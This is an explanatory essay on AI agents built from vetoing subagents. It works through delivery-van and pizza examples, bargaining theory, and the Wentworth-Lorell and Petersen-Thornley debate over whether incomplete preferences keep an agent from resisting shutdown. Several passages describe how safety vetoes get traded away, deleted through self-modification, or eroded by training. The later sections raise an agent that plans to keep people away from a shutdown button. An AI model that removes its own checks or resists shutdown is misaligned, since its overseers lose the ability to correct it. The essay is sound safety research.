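# How internal checks and balances break down in AI agents built from several subagents

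## Committees inside an agent, and what it means for one to last

A composite agent makes choices by combining the differing preferences of several parts under a fixed rule. These parts are called subagents or members, and they sometimes have their own beliefs too. Some researchers use this model to describe minds that nobody designed, including human ones. Others propose building artificial agents this way because a part that can block an action could serve as an internal check. An agent that learns, makes binding agreements with itself or builds its own replacement can lose that check in several ways.

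### Three members and a delivery van

An agent that picks routes for a delivery van might have three members, one each for speed, cost and safety. Each member has a utility function, a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. The van currently uses the old road, and the agent changes route only if all three members consent. Each member therefore has a veto, the power to stop the whole agent from taking an action.

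| Route | Speed | Cost | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old road | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring road | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Bypass | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Toll motorway | 9 | 3 | 3 |

When an outcome is uncertain, a member averages its scores for the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose the speed member scores a clear motorway at 10 and a jammed one at 5. If the motorway is clear on 80% of days and jammed on the rest, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. An agent that scores every outcome with one number and picks the action with the highest average score is an expected utility maximizer. Each member fits this definition, but the committee as a whole doesn't because of the consent rule.

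From the old road, all three members accept a move to any of the other routes. Each of these moves is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Moving to the bypass, for example, raises the three numbers from 2, 2 and 2 to 5, 6 and 5. If the van is on the ring road, all three members still accept the bypass, but the cost and safety members block the motorway because it would lower the cost member's number from 5 to 3 and the safety member's from 4 to 3. If the van is on the motorway, the speed member blocks both the ring road and the bypass. The committee never moves between the motorway and the bypass, and which of them it ends up on depends on which offer came first. Both routes are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement on either is possible.

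Preferences like these are incomplete, which means they leave some pairs of options unranked rather than ranking them as equal. John Wentworth and David Lorell explain in their 2023 essay *Why Not Subagents?* that a single utility function can't represent such preferences, because it would have to treat each unranked pair as a tie. The motorway would then tie with both the ring road and the bypass, so the ring road and the bypass would tie with each other, yet every member prefers the bypass.

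In an earlier essay, *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued the converse, that if an agent chooses among finitely many options and its preferences never run in a circle, then some committee with unanimous consent would have exactly those preferences. The smallest such committee can be smaller than the real one. For the four routes, two members are enough because cost and safety happen to rank the routes identically, so someone who watched only the van could not discover that the program has a third. "Committee" may therefore describe how an agent is built or just be a convenient description of its behaviour, and Wentworth's argument supports only the latter. He also suggests, as a hypothesis, that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee.

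### Why anyone would want one

Much of the case for internal vetoes rests on the dangers of the alternative, a capable agent with one goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled an agent whose goal includes only some of the attributes people care about. They proved that if the agent's optimization converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. More recent theorems show that a goal can be dangerous even when it is almost entirely right. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a railway junction with four possible settings. Three are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which crashes two trains, is worth 0. An agent that agrees on the first three values but scores the crash at 1.0 will steer towards the crash as its power grows. They show more generally that in a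 finite world where people regard no state as perfect, there is a catastrophic goal of this kind that scores only one state wrongly.

That result shows what can slip through a test but doesn't estimate how often it would. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to a claim about what tends to happen. It gives conditions under which virtually any fixed goal defined over outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. A coding agent that runs an energy grid does little harm by acting at random, because it needs competence to find the strange policy that maximizes its score.

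Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose from the best few percent of actions rather than always taking the best one, and Marklund and colleagues suggest limits on capability. A committee whose members have vetoes would be another way to limit optimization, though none of these papers recommends one. At the railway junction, a second member would block the crash if it had the correct value for it, but not if it shared the first member's mistake. The protection therefore depends on the members making different mistakes.

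Uncertainty about values gives a separate reason. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either a room with an unconscious patient or a room with insulin that may save many diabetics. A rule about people in immediate danger favours the patient, and a count of expected lives may favour the insulin. If the robot's designers don't know which moral theory is right, they can build in both and weight each by their credence in it, meaning how probable they think it is.

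Caution is another reason to leave some options unranked. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have a robot learn several utility functions from one person and treat an option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. In one of their examples, an option with scores of 9.47 and 3.05 ranks above one with 7.25 and 1.79, but neither above nor below one with 9.1 and 8.88. They leave such pairs unranked deliberately, because a person choosing between options they can't compare will pick differently on different days, and a robot that interprets this as irrationality has less reason to submit to that person's supervision.

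The best-known designed committee is probably the moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched in the blog post *Moral uncertainty* (2009). Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. With 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism, the parliament mostly serves the egoist delegates but concedes a few things that matter greatly to the utilitarian ones, such as a donation to research on existential risks. Bostrom says he wants to avoid the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of letting one favourite theory decide everything.

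*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the idea with a diner called Kira. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that vertebrates count too, 10% that all animals do, and 20% that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. Under the theory she finds most likely, she should order the pork pie. A parliament of delegates representing these views would plausibly settle on lentil curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none strongly opposes.

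No delegate in this parliament has a veto. Minorities are protected because the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, which gives them a reason to make concessions even to a small bloc. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know it. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would work this out over time, and they stipulate that imaginary ones do not. That stipulation is fine for a thought experiment, but it is harder to make for subagents that learn.

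They also acknowledge that when a parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can make a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below another available sequence, because no delegate can give way on one decision in exchange for something in a later one. Settling all decisions in one enormous bargain removes this problem but makes the procedure unusable.

### Adding goals up, or bargaining over them

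A parliament and a unanimity rule are two ways to combine goals, but the simplest is a weighted sum, which multiplies each member's utility by a weight and adds the results. If every weight is 1, the bypass scores 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 and the motorway scores 9 + 3 + 3 = 15. If speed has a weight of 2 instead, the motorway wins, 24 to 21. An agent that maximizes a sum like this has a single utility function, and its preferences have no gaps.

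A weighted sum also gives no member a veto. A fifth option, taking the motorway at twice the speed limit, might be worth 16 to the speed member, 3 to the cost member and 0 to the safety member. With equal weights it would score 19 and beat the other four. Under unanimous consent the safety member would block it, since even the old road gives safety a 2. A veto stops large gains for the other members from outweighing a loss to safety, unless the safety member agrees to the trade.

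Some weighting schemes can overrule a unanimous committee. Szabo and Modgil let the weights differ from action to action, because a theory may be more reliable about some actions than others. Suppose two theories give action A scores of 10 and 2, and action B scores of 9 and 1, so that both prefer A. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 for A but 0.5 and 0.5 for B, then A gets 2.8 and B wins with 5. Szabo and Modgil consider this related to Simpson's paradox and not necessarily a fault.

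Bargaining theory offers something between a sum and a veto. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies it to a person torn between moral theories, on the grounds that the parts may conflict but "only the agent as a whole can act". Its main tool is the Nash bargaining solution, the option that maximizes the product of the members' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without agreement. If the van's disagreement point is the old road, the bypass wins with a product of 3 × 4 × 3 = 36, against 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 for the ring road and 7 × 1 × 1 = 7 for the motorway. Speeding is ruled out because safety would do worse than without agreement.

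If the speed member's numbers all double, every product doubles and the bypass still wins, but the weighted sum switches to the motorway. This matters because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. To let some members count for more, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory. The method is sensitive to the disagreement point. If failure to agree left the speed member with 4.8 instead of 2, the bypass would score 0.2 × 4 × 3 = 2.4 and the motorway would win with 4.2 × 1 × 1 = 4.2. A member with little to lose from a breakdown has a stronger bargaining position. Nobody knows what "failure to agree" would mean for moral theories, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt try several candidates. In a committee with vetoes, the natural candidate is whatever a veto leaves in place.

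### What it means to last

If the van's program can rewrite itself, will it keep the consent rule? In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask more generally whether an earlier stage of an agent wants to modify a later one. The earlier stage trusts the later one if it has the chance to modify it but doesn't want to. A set of properties "tiles" when earlier stages trust later ones with respect to changes that could remove those properties. Similarly, a design is reflectively stable if an agent that is built to it and can modify itself doesn't want to change the design.

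A claim that a design is stable needs to list the available changes, since a design may be stable against small edits but not against a complete rewrite. Demski and colleagues also doubt that a desirable property can usually tile, or persist through self-modification, in isolation. Whatever else the argument for its survival relies on has to survive too, so the analysis has to cover the whole design. Their own theorems on self-modification concern agents that already maximize expected utility.

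If a committee applies the same consent rule to changes to its program as to changes of route, deleting the safety member's veto requires the safety member's consent. The veto could still be lost, because the safety member might consent if it gets enough in return, or the change might be made without a vote.

Whether a change comes up for a vote depends on how it happens. Change through learning from evidence is the least noticeable, because the consent rule stays the same while the members' beliefs or influence shift. In a moral parliament, a theory loses delegates when there is a good argument against it. In the van, if the safety member's accident forecasts keep proving wrong and the speed member's keep proving right, the safety member may come to rely on the speed member's forecasts and then rarely use its veto.

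Outside training differs because a process that isn't part of the agent makes the changes. A designer, evolution or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers step by step to improve a score) may rewrite the members' preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* mentions all three as forces that could reshape an agent whose members never look ahead. These changes don't require the members' consent, and the score doesn't necessarily reward keeping the members.

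In deliberate self-modification, the agent changes itself by signing a binding agreement, editing its code or building a successor, a later version that takes its place. Reflective stability is a guarantee about this route alone, because it is the only one where the agent's own wish to change or stay the same decides the outcome. Training could still dissolve a committee that wants to keep its rules, and a committee that wants to abolish its rules may keep them for years if it has no means of changing them.

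The committee can fail in several ways, and they overlap.

- One member gains control. The other vetoes may survive on paper, but the van always goes where the speed member wants.
- Members give up vetoes by agreement. Safety promises not to block the motorway on weekdays, say, and speed promises not to block the bypass at weekends. Wentworth and Lorell argue that when a committee as a whole has gaps in its preferences like the van's, its members can all expect to gain from a suitable contract.
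- The successor has a single utility function. The new program adds up the three columns, and if the table includes the fifth option, it speeds.

An agreement among subagents can lead to a single utility function, but it can also replace one veto with another, in which case the agent is still a committee. Training can produce a single utility function without any agreement.

Gridlock is the opposite failure, in which every member keeps its veto but the agent can no longer act. If each member independently accepts half of all proposed changes, a committee of three lets through one in eight, and a committee of ten about one in a thousand. When no option wins on every utility function, the robot that Benavoli and colleagues describe stays undecided and takes no action. Whether inaction is safe depends on what happens in the meantime. A van that stays on the old road is delayed a little, but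 if the firefighting robot waits too long in the corridor, it can save neither the patient nor the insulin.

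## Two members who trade away their vetoes

A committee in gridlock has a reason to change its rules, because its members can often see improvements that their vetoes block. John Wentworth did not at first see this as a threat to the vetoes. In *Why Subagents?* he started from the coherence theorems, which say roughly that a system either maximizes some utility function or wastes resources. Someone with circular preferences, for instance, will pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with what they started with. A committee whose members must all consent has no utility function, yet nobody can exploit it this way. A series of trades that returned the committee to where it started, but with less money, would leave at least one member worse off, and that member would have vetoed one of the trades.

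His main real-world example was a financial market. What a market as a whole will buy or sell depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders. He argued that the traders would never spontaneously redistribute that wealth among themselves, so the gaps in the market's preferences would remain.

Wentworth gave this up four years later, after the AI safety researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that the model included trades but left out contracts. A committee with vetoes refuses every sure loss, but it lacks the stronger property of taking every sure gain. For example, two traders might know that a coin flip will decide which of them is offered a million dollars, at a cost of one dollar to the other. If both have to sign the offer when it arrives, the one who would lose the dollar refuses. But if they promise before the flip to sign either offer, each expects to gain about half a million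 dollars.

*Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, applies this to committees in general. They wrote it in response to a contest entry by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposed using incomplete preferences to build an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. If the members of such an agent would agree to remove the gaps in its preferences, the agent would lose this safety property.

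### Choosing a pizza

The essay's two members, John and David, hold one pizza at a time. They are occasionally offered a different topping, and they accept it only if both prefer it to the one they have.

| Topping | David | John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

They agree about cheese and sausage, and both like pepperoni better than mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. John blocks any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. So if they have mushroom and nobody offers them pepperoni directly, they can't get it by trading through anchovy, even though both would rather have it.

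Under the contract, John promises not to block a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to block a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose David and John start half of all evenings with mushroom and the other half with anchovy. Each evening they get one offer, either to swap mushroom for anchovy or to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they make no trades, so David expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 and John expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. If both waive their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so David expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5 and John expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Each is half a point better off on average, even though every trade makes one of them worse off.

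The offers may be less even. For example, anchovy might be offered on only half of the mushroom evenings, while pepperoni is still available on every anchovy evening.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both waive | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| John waives, David waives with probability 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

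Under the plain contract, John now gets the whole gain, so David has no reason to sign. If the anchovy offer came on a quarter of the mushroom evenings, David would expect 1.75 and refuse.

Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is a random draw at signing that decides whether David's waiver takes effect, here with probability 1/2. Each of the two waived trades then happens a quarter of the time, so the pair eats anchovy as often as before. The only change is that a quarter of all evenings move from mushroom to pepperoni, which is worth one point to each of them on those evenings, or 0.25 on average.

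But if the draw leaves David with his veto, John has given up his own for nothing and expects 1.25, less than the 1.5 he had without a contract. He would then cancel the contract if he could.

### From one contract to a single ranking

The pizza problem is a case of what Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness. An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if, for some three options A, B and C, it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

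The delivery van is another example, with the ring road as A, the bypass as B and the toll motorway as C. If the cost and safety members stop blocking the switch from ring road to motorway, the cost member loses 2 points and the safety member loses 1 each time the van makes it. If the speed member stops blocking the switch from motorway to bypass, it loses 4 points each time. But when the two switches happen equally often, the van uses the motorway as much as before, and some ring-road trips become bypass trips. All three members score the bypass one point higher than the ring road, and that gain is enough for the safety member to give up its veto.

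In the general case, let p be the probability that the contract makes the agent accept C in place of A, and q the probability that it makes the agent accept B in place of C. Raising p makes C more common, and raising q makes it rarer. Suppose both start at 1. If C is then more common than it was without a contract, lowering p alone can bring C back to its old frequency. If C is rarer, lowering q alone can do so, as in the second pizza case. Because C's frequency changes continuously, some value of the lowered probability restores it exactly. The only net change is then a shift from A to B, which every member prefers.

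So whenever a strongly incomplete trio exists, the members have a contract that is better than no contract. If no such trio is left, any remaining gaps behave like ties. Options can then be grouped together if the agent has no preference among them. If the agent prefers one option in some group to one option in another, it must prefer everything in the first group to everything in the second, since otherwise a strongly incomplete trio would exist. The groups can therefore be ranked from least to most preferred, and the rank of an option's group can serve as its utility.

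When John and David are both certain to waive their vetoes, their joint ranking from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Adding the scores in their two columns gives the same order, with totals of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 0. Someone who saw only which pizzas they chose could take the pair for a single agent that maximizes the sum.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and hope someone else will make it rigorous. They leave open which ranking a committee with many gaps will end up with. They also admit that moving probability from A to B can affect whatever comes after A and B, though they expect the effect to be good once members score each option by what it leads to.

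The result also falls short of an expected utility maximizer because the ladder ranks only finished pizzas. An expected utility maximizer must also rank gambles, which requires further conditions. One of them, independence, says that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles shouldn't reverse the preference between them. A reader raised this gap in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, and the discussion didn't resolve it.

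Another reader noticed that a randomized contract may still pass up gains. If the offer to go from C to B comes three times as often as the offer to go from A to C, the contract allows the move from C to B with probability 1/3, so when one offer of each kind arrives, the agent gets from A to B only a third of the time. The members still have reason to trade away their vetoes, because the argument requires only that some contract be better than none. A contract better than the randomized one would give them even more reason to sign.

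### What the members must foresee and enforce

The model's least natural assumption is that John and David judge each offer as if it were the last, yet sign a contract purely for the sake of later offers. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia". The assumption makes sense if outside training sets the preferences in advance, but then the members don't bargain anything away.

What if the members look ahead all the time? Suppose each offer now names the topping it replaces. John and David have mushroom, and they know that they can first swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but never mushroom for pepperoni directly. Both would be better off finishing with pepperoni. Once they have anchovy, however, David does best by blocking pepperoni. John can foresee that, so he blocks anchovy, and they stay with mushroom, which gives David 1 and John 2 when they could have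 had 2 and 3. A binding promise from David would solve the problem. The essay doesn't work through this sequence, but its numbers suggest that foresight alone does not remove the motive for a contract. (Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that an agent can avoid the problem with a different choice rule, one that compares whole sequences of trades.)

Foresight also changes what the members bargain over. If vegetarians nearby are eager to swap sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth more than its place in the table suggests. Its value falls as time to find one of them runs out, or if the pair learns that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a realistic contract would have to be a policy that responds to new information rather than a fixed ranking of toppings. I see no reason why such a policy couldn't leave one member with its veto in some circumstances,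 and the essay doesn't rule it out.

Shared beliefs matter because both members must expect to gain from the same contract. In the earlier example, half the evenings start with mushroom and half with anchovy. If David thinks the anchovy offer will come on one mushroom evening in ten, and John thinks it will come on eight in ten, no pair of probabilities looks good to both. David expects to get too little anchovy, and John expects to eat too much of it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that differing beliefs also make new contracts possible, such as bets and insurance.

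A bet can remove vetoes more completely than the pizza contract does. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an agent with two members, each with a veto. One pursues the agent's ordinary task and reasons as if nobody will press the shutdown button. The other wants the agent to shut down and reasons as if somebody certainly will. Each gives the other full control in the case it treats as impossible, so once it is clear whether the button has been pressed, one member decides everything. The designers intend this, and both vetoes still restrain the agent until then. In the discussion of the proposal, Wentworth adds that if the argument about contracts generalizes, the pair should still amount to an expected utility maximizer of some sort, but the probability it assigns to the button being pressed would mostly reflect the members' relative bargaining power and not the evidence.

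The vetoes depend most directly on the assumption about enforcement. David wants to break his promise as soon as the anchovy arrives, and John wants to break his if the random draw goes against him. Members who can edit the program they share may find it easy to bind themselves, because they can delete the lines that carry out a veto, but this is much harder for members who can only make promises.

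A contract also fails if one side's promise will never apply. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, David's promise gives John nothing, so John keeps his veto. One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* gave the example of two people dying on a desert island, where a boat may come that can save only one. Neither will agree to a plan that saves only the other, and no later trade can undo a death. Another reader answered that people can make a deal in advance. That helps if both have something to gain from an uncertain outcome, but not if the plan already specifies who will die.

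### Bargaining that fails

Even when good contracts exist, the members have to agree on one. When the anchovy offer comes on half of the mushroom evenings and John always waives his veto, David can waive his with any probability from 1/4 to 1 without leaving either of them worse off than before. David prefers 1/4 and John prefers 1. A probability of 1/2 keeps anchovy as common as before, while the Nash bargaining solution is 5/8. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the committee could be left with its gaps if bargaining breaks down.

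The bargaining could well break down. A reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* observed that any member with a veto can demand a share of the gains and threaten to block everything if it doesn't get it. If the two members' demands are incompatible, they keep their vetoes and both end up worse off than if they had agreed. Negotiating may also be a burden in itself. The randomized contract gains John and David 0.25 each, so if the burden of drawing it up outweighs that gain for either of them, they will leave things as they are.

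Real markets offer some weak evidence that contracting costs matter. If the members of a market could all gain from a contract that completes the market's preferences, a third party could arrange it and take a cut. One reader imagined an entrepreneur offering residents who keep vetoing one another's building projects a deal in which each gives up some vetoes with a carefully chosen probability. Wentworth and Lorell say most economists deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximizer. This could mean that there is a lot of money to be made from such contracts, that the economists have missed something, or that contracting costs are high. However, a reader who had searched the economics literature found no general proof that markets lack a utility function, and suspected that economists meant something narrower.

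Private information can prevent a deal even when the parties can talk freely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for a seller with one object and a single buyer, where each knows only their own valuation and either might value the object more. In that setting, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more, if both can refuse to take part and no outsider pays a subsidy. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, interprets the theorem as showing that private information is a basic transaction cost.

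Two members can fail to make a trade that would benefit both, because each gains by misstating its valuation. Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each side names a price, and they trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its valuation plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its valuation plus 1/12. If a safety member would lose 0.5 by giving up a veto and a speed member would gain 0.7, the safety member asks for about 0.58 and the speed member offers 0.55. They don't trade, although any price between 0.5 and 0.7 would have benefited both.

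For these valuations, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure achieves larger total gains on average than this one, under which a sale happens only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It loses about 44% of the worthwhile deals but only about 16% of the total gains. If vetoes sell in the same way, private information mostly prevents the sale of vetoes that the other members don't much mind, and a veto that blocks a large gain for them will probably still be sold.

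It is also doubtful how far the theorem applies to subagents. The theorem assumes that each trader's valuation is private, but members of one program may be able to read one another's utility functions. It also assumes that valuations are spread over a continuous range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each side has only two possible valuations and a fixed price works perfectly. Finally, the theorem assumes that money is worth the same to a trader whatever else happens. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that without this assumption efficient trade is possible in some natural cases, and subagents that swap vetoes may have nothing like money.

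The obstacle to selling vetoes also depends on each member's right to refuse to bargain. Earlier economists had found procedures that always produce efficient trades without a subsidy, but a trader who already knows their own valuation may expect to lose by taking part. A committee could remove the obstacle by forcing its members to bargain under such a procedure, but forcing them would already override a veto.

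### Vetoes without a price

Frictions like these only delay a sale or force the buyer to offer more. Some members might refuse to sell on any terms. Neither essay examines this possibility, so what follows is inference from their model.

A safety member with finite stakes will waive its veto for a large enough concession. If it scores an accident at −1,000,000 and the other members offer it a concession worth 2 points, it will waive its veto over any action that adds less than two chances in a million of an accident. A single waiver may be sensible. After 500,000 waivers at about that level of risk, the expected number of accidents is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The member agreed to every waiver and, by its own scoring, was compensated for each. People outside the agent may disagree with that scoring, especially if only the safety member values the concessions.

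An alternative is a member that looks first at the probability of an accident and considers everything else only to break ties, so no benefit would make up for additional risk. Such a member can still trade away its veto, because a contract that keeps C equally common adds no risk. Suppose John hates anchovy in this absolute way. In the first pizza case, the pair eats anchovy on half of all evenings with or without a contract, but the contract gives John pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other half, so he signs. He lets the pair move to anchovy on evenings when he could have prevented it, in return for getting rid of it on the others.

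A member that gives absolute priority to preventing a harm will therefore refuse every trade for its veto only if the other members have no way to reduce the same risk elsewhere. A veto over irreversible harm comes closer to being untradeable, because no later trade can undo the harm. The other members have nothing to offer if the agent's present course carries no risk of that harm. But if it carries some risk, they can offer to lower it, and a member with absolute priorities would give up all its vetoes over lower priorities to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

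Such a member is also impractical. Every trip adds some risk of an accident, so a van with an absolute safety member would stay parked. The designers could tell it to ignore risks below one in a million, but then the other members could take a million risks just under the limit without giving up anything in return.

The remaining possibility is a veto that doesn't depend on outcomes. A member might refuse to let the agent take a certain kind of action, no matter what it gets in return or how often the same harm would happen if it refused. An automatic check could also block the action, and the other members couldn't bribe it because it has no preferences. Neither fits the pizza model, in which every member scores states of the world and will trade one for another. The other members can't get rid of this kind of veto by trading, but they might still delete it if the rules for changing the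 program don't let it block its own removal.

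## An agent that plans ahead and keeps its preferences incomplete

Elliott Thornley, whose shutdown proposal the contract argument targets, disputes its suggestion that any gap in an agent's preferences is temporary. He replies that the pizza pair miss the better pizza because of their short-sighted choice rule, not the gaps in their preferences. An agent that considered where a series of offers leads could get the better pizza without changing its preferences, so it would have no reason to sign a contract.

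*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops this reply in detail. It proposes a rule for planning with incomplete preferences, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves that an agent following it avoids both sure losses and missed gains. Petersen and John Wentworth then disagreed about whether such an agent's preferences stay incomplete in any sense that matters.

### Comparing whole plans

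Among the delivery van's routes, the bypass beats the ring road, and the motorway is unranked against both. Suppose the van is on the ring road and knows it will be offered a switch to the motorway. If it accepts, it will then be offered a switch from the motorway to the bypass. Under the consent rule, the van never makes the first switch, so it never reaches the bypass.

An agent using Dynamic Strong Maximality starts by listing its plans. It can stay on the ring road, switch once and stay on the motorway, or switch twice and end on the bypass. It then discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Staying on the ring road is worse than ending on the bypass, so the agent discards that plan. It may then pick either the motorway or the bypass.

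At every later choice the agent repeats the procedure, but it also rejects any plan that was already worse than another when both were available. This matters if the offers run the other way, from the bypass to the motorway and then from the motorway to the ring road. An agent that accepts any unranked swap could end up with the ring road, which every member likes less than the bypass. The planning agent rules out the ring road at the start. If it chooses the motorway and then receives the second offer, it doesn't rank the ring road below the motorway, but it refuses because it gave up the bypass, which was better than the ring road.

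The agent's choice between the motorway and the ring road therefore depends on an option it no longer has. Some philosophers consider that irrational. Thornley answers that a designer needs only an agent that can make a plan and stick to it, whether or not doing so counts as rational.

Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent can keep its incomplete preferences while its members lose the power to block a change they dislike. Suppose the van is on the ring road and gets a single offer to switch to the motorway, with no later offers. The consent rule keeps it on the ring road. Dynamic Strong Maximality permits either route, although the switch leaves the safety member one point worse off. A designer could add a tie-breaker that favours plans every member prefers to the starting point. In the first example, the van would then go to the bypass by way of the motorway, but only if the speed member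 were bound by a promise not to change its mind halfway, like the one the pizza pair needed.

### What the rule guarantees

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

When there is no uncertainty, even an agent with no foresight is unexploitable if its preferences contain no chain in which each option is at least as good as the next and yet the last is strictly better than the first. An agent must plan to become opportunistic, and Petersen proves results for several ways of planning.

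The simplest planner picks a permitted plan, takes a step and reconsiders. If it knows the whole decision tree, it can reach every outcome that hasn't been discarded, and no others. This also holds with chance events, as long as their probability doesn't depend on what the agent will do afterwards. That condition usually holds for a traffic jam, but it fails when a dispatcher decides whether to make an offer by predicting how the van would react to it.

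A planner that predicts its own later choices by reasoning backwards from the end of the tree can also handle the dispatcher. The memory of earlier, better plans matters here, because Petersen shows that the same backward reasoning can miss a sure gain without it. An agent that commits to its first plan and follows it even against its later preferences, as in updateless choice, gets the guarantee almost by definition.

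These theorems assume a finite tree, precise probabilities, and an agent that knows what choices it may face later. Without that knowledge, an agent can settle for one option and then discover that the other branch led to something better, even if its preferences are complete.

### Has the agent completed its preferences anyway?

An agent that avoids every missed gain might do so by filling in the gaps in its preferences. Researchers call this trammelling. The agent's choices gradually constrain it until it acts as if its preferences were complete.

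Petersen argues that this doesn't happen for choices the agent foresees. A mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water picks one and walks towards it. Anyone watching can now predict where the mule will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers that option, since it could equally have picked the other. Similarly, an agent halfway through a plan looks as if it prefers where it is going, when it only chose one of several permissible plans. Petersen presents this as a conceptual argument and does not claim to have proved it.

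An unforeseen choice can leave an agent with only one permissible option even when it ranks neither option above the other. Suppose the van believes it is making a final choice between the bypass and the motorway, and takes the motorway. Someone then unexpectedly offers it the ring road, which it considers worse than the bypass. Petersen's extended rule forbids choosing anything worse than an option the agent knew it could have had, so the van must refuse the ring road, even though the ring road and the motorway are still unranked.

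Petersen proves limits on trammelling for transitive preferences and decision trees without chance events. If the tree grows but no new outcomes appear, the agent can still choose freely among its original permitted options. If new outcomes do appear, it can still choose freely among available options that are unranked against one another and not worse than anything else. If the outcomes fall into separate groups, with every pair inside a group ranked and no pair across groups ranked, at least one option per group stays open to the agent, however many choices it faces.

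The van's full list of routes doesn't divide that way. The old road ranks below both the ring road and the motorway, so it would belong in a group with each, but those two are unranked against each other. The motorway and the bypass are still protected, since no route ranks above them. The preferences Thornley proposes fit the grouped case better because he wants no ranking between outcomes with different shutdown times.

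Wentworth objects, in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". When the agent starts up, it somehow picks one of the permitted plans, and from then on it acts like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. Perhaps nobody will know in advance which preferences those will be. But if the agent picks a plan that involves keeping people away from the shutdown button, the fact that it could have picked another is not very reassuring.

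Petersen and Wentworth mean different things by completing a preference. For Petersen, preferences become more complete when the set of permissible options shrinks. An agent that chose the bypass today might choose the motorway if it faced the same decision tree again, and a complete strict ranking would rule that out. Wentworth wants to know whether the agent, once it is running, would ever spend resources to change whether somebody presses the button.

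When the agent goes through a known decision tree once, the two hardly disagree about its behaviour, because both expect it to adopt a plan and follow it. They came closest to a testable disagreement when Wentworth asked for a worked case in which offers arrive by chance and the agent may commit itself beforehand. The van example can provide such a case, although neither of them used it. Each morning the van starts on the ring road or the motorway with equal probability. From the ring road it can switch to the motorway, and from the motorway it can switch to the bypass. It chooses a policy before it knows where it will start.

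| Policy | Speed | Cost | Safety | Matching complete ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse both switches | 6.5 | 4 | 3.5 | None |
| Accept both switches | 7 | 4.5 | 4 | Bypass, motorway, ring road |
| Accept only the motorway | 9 | 3 | 3 | Motorway, bypass, ring road |
| Accept only the bypass | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | Bypass, ring road, motorway |

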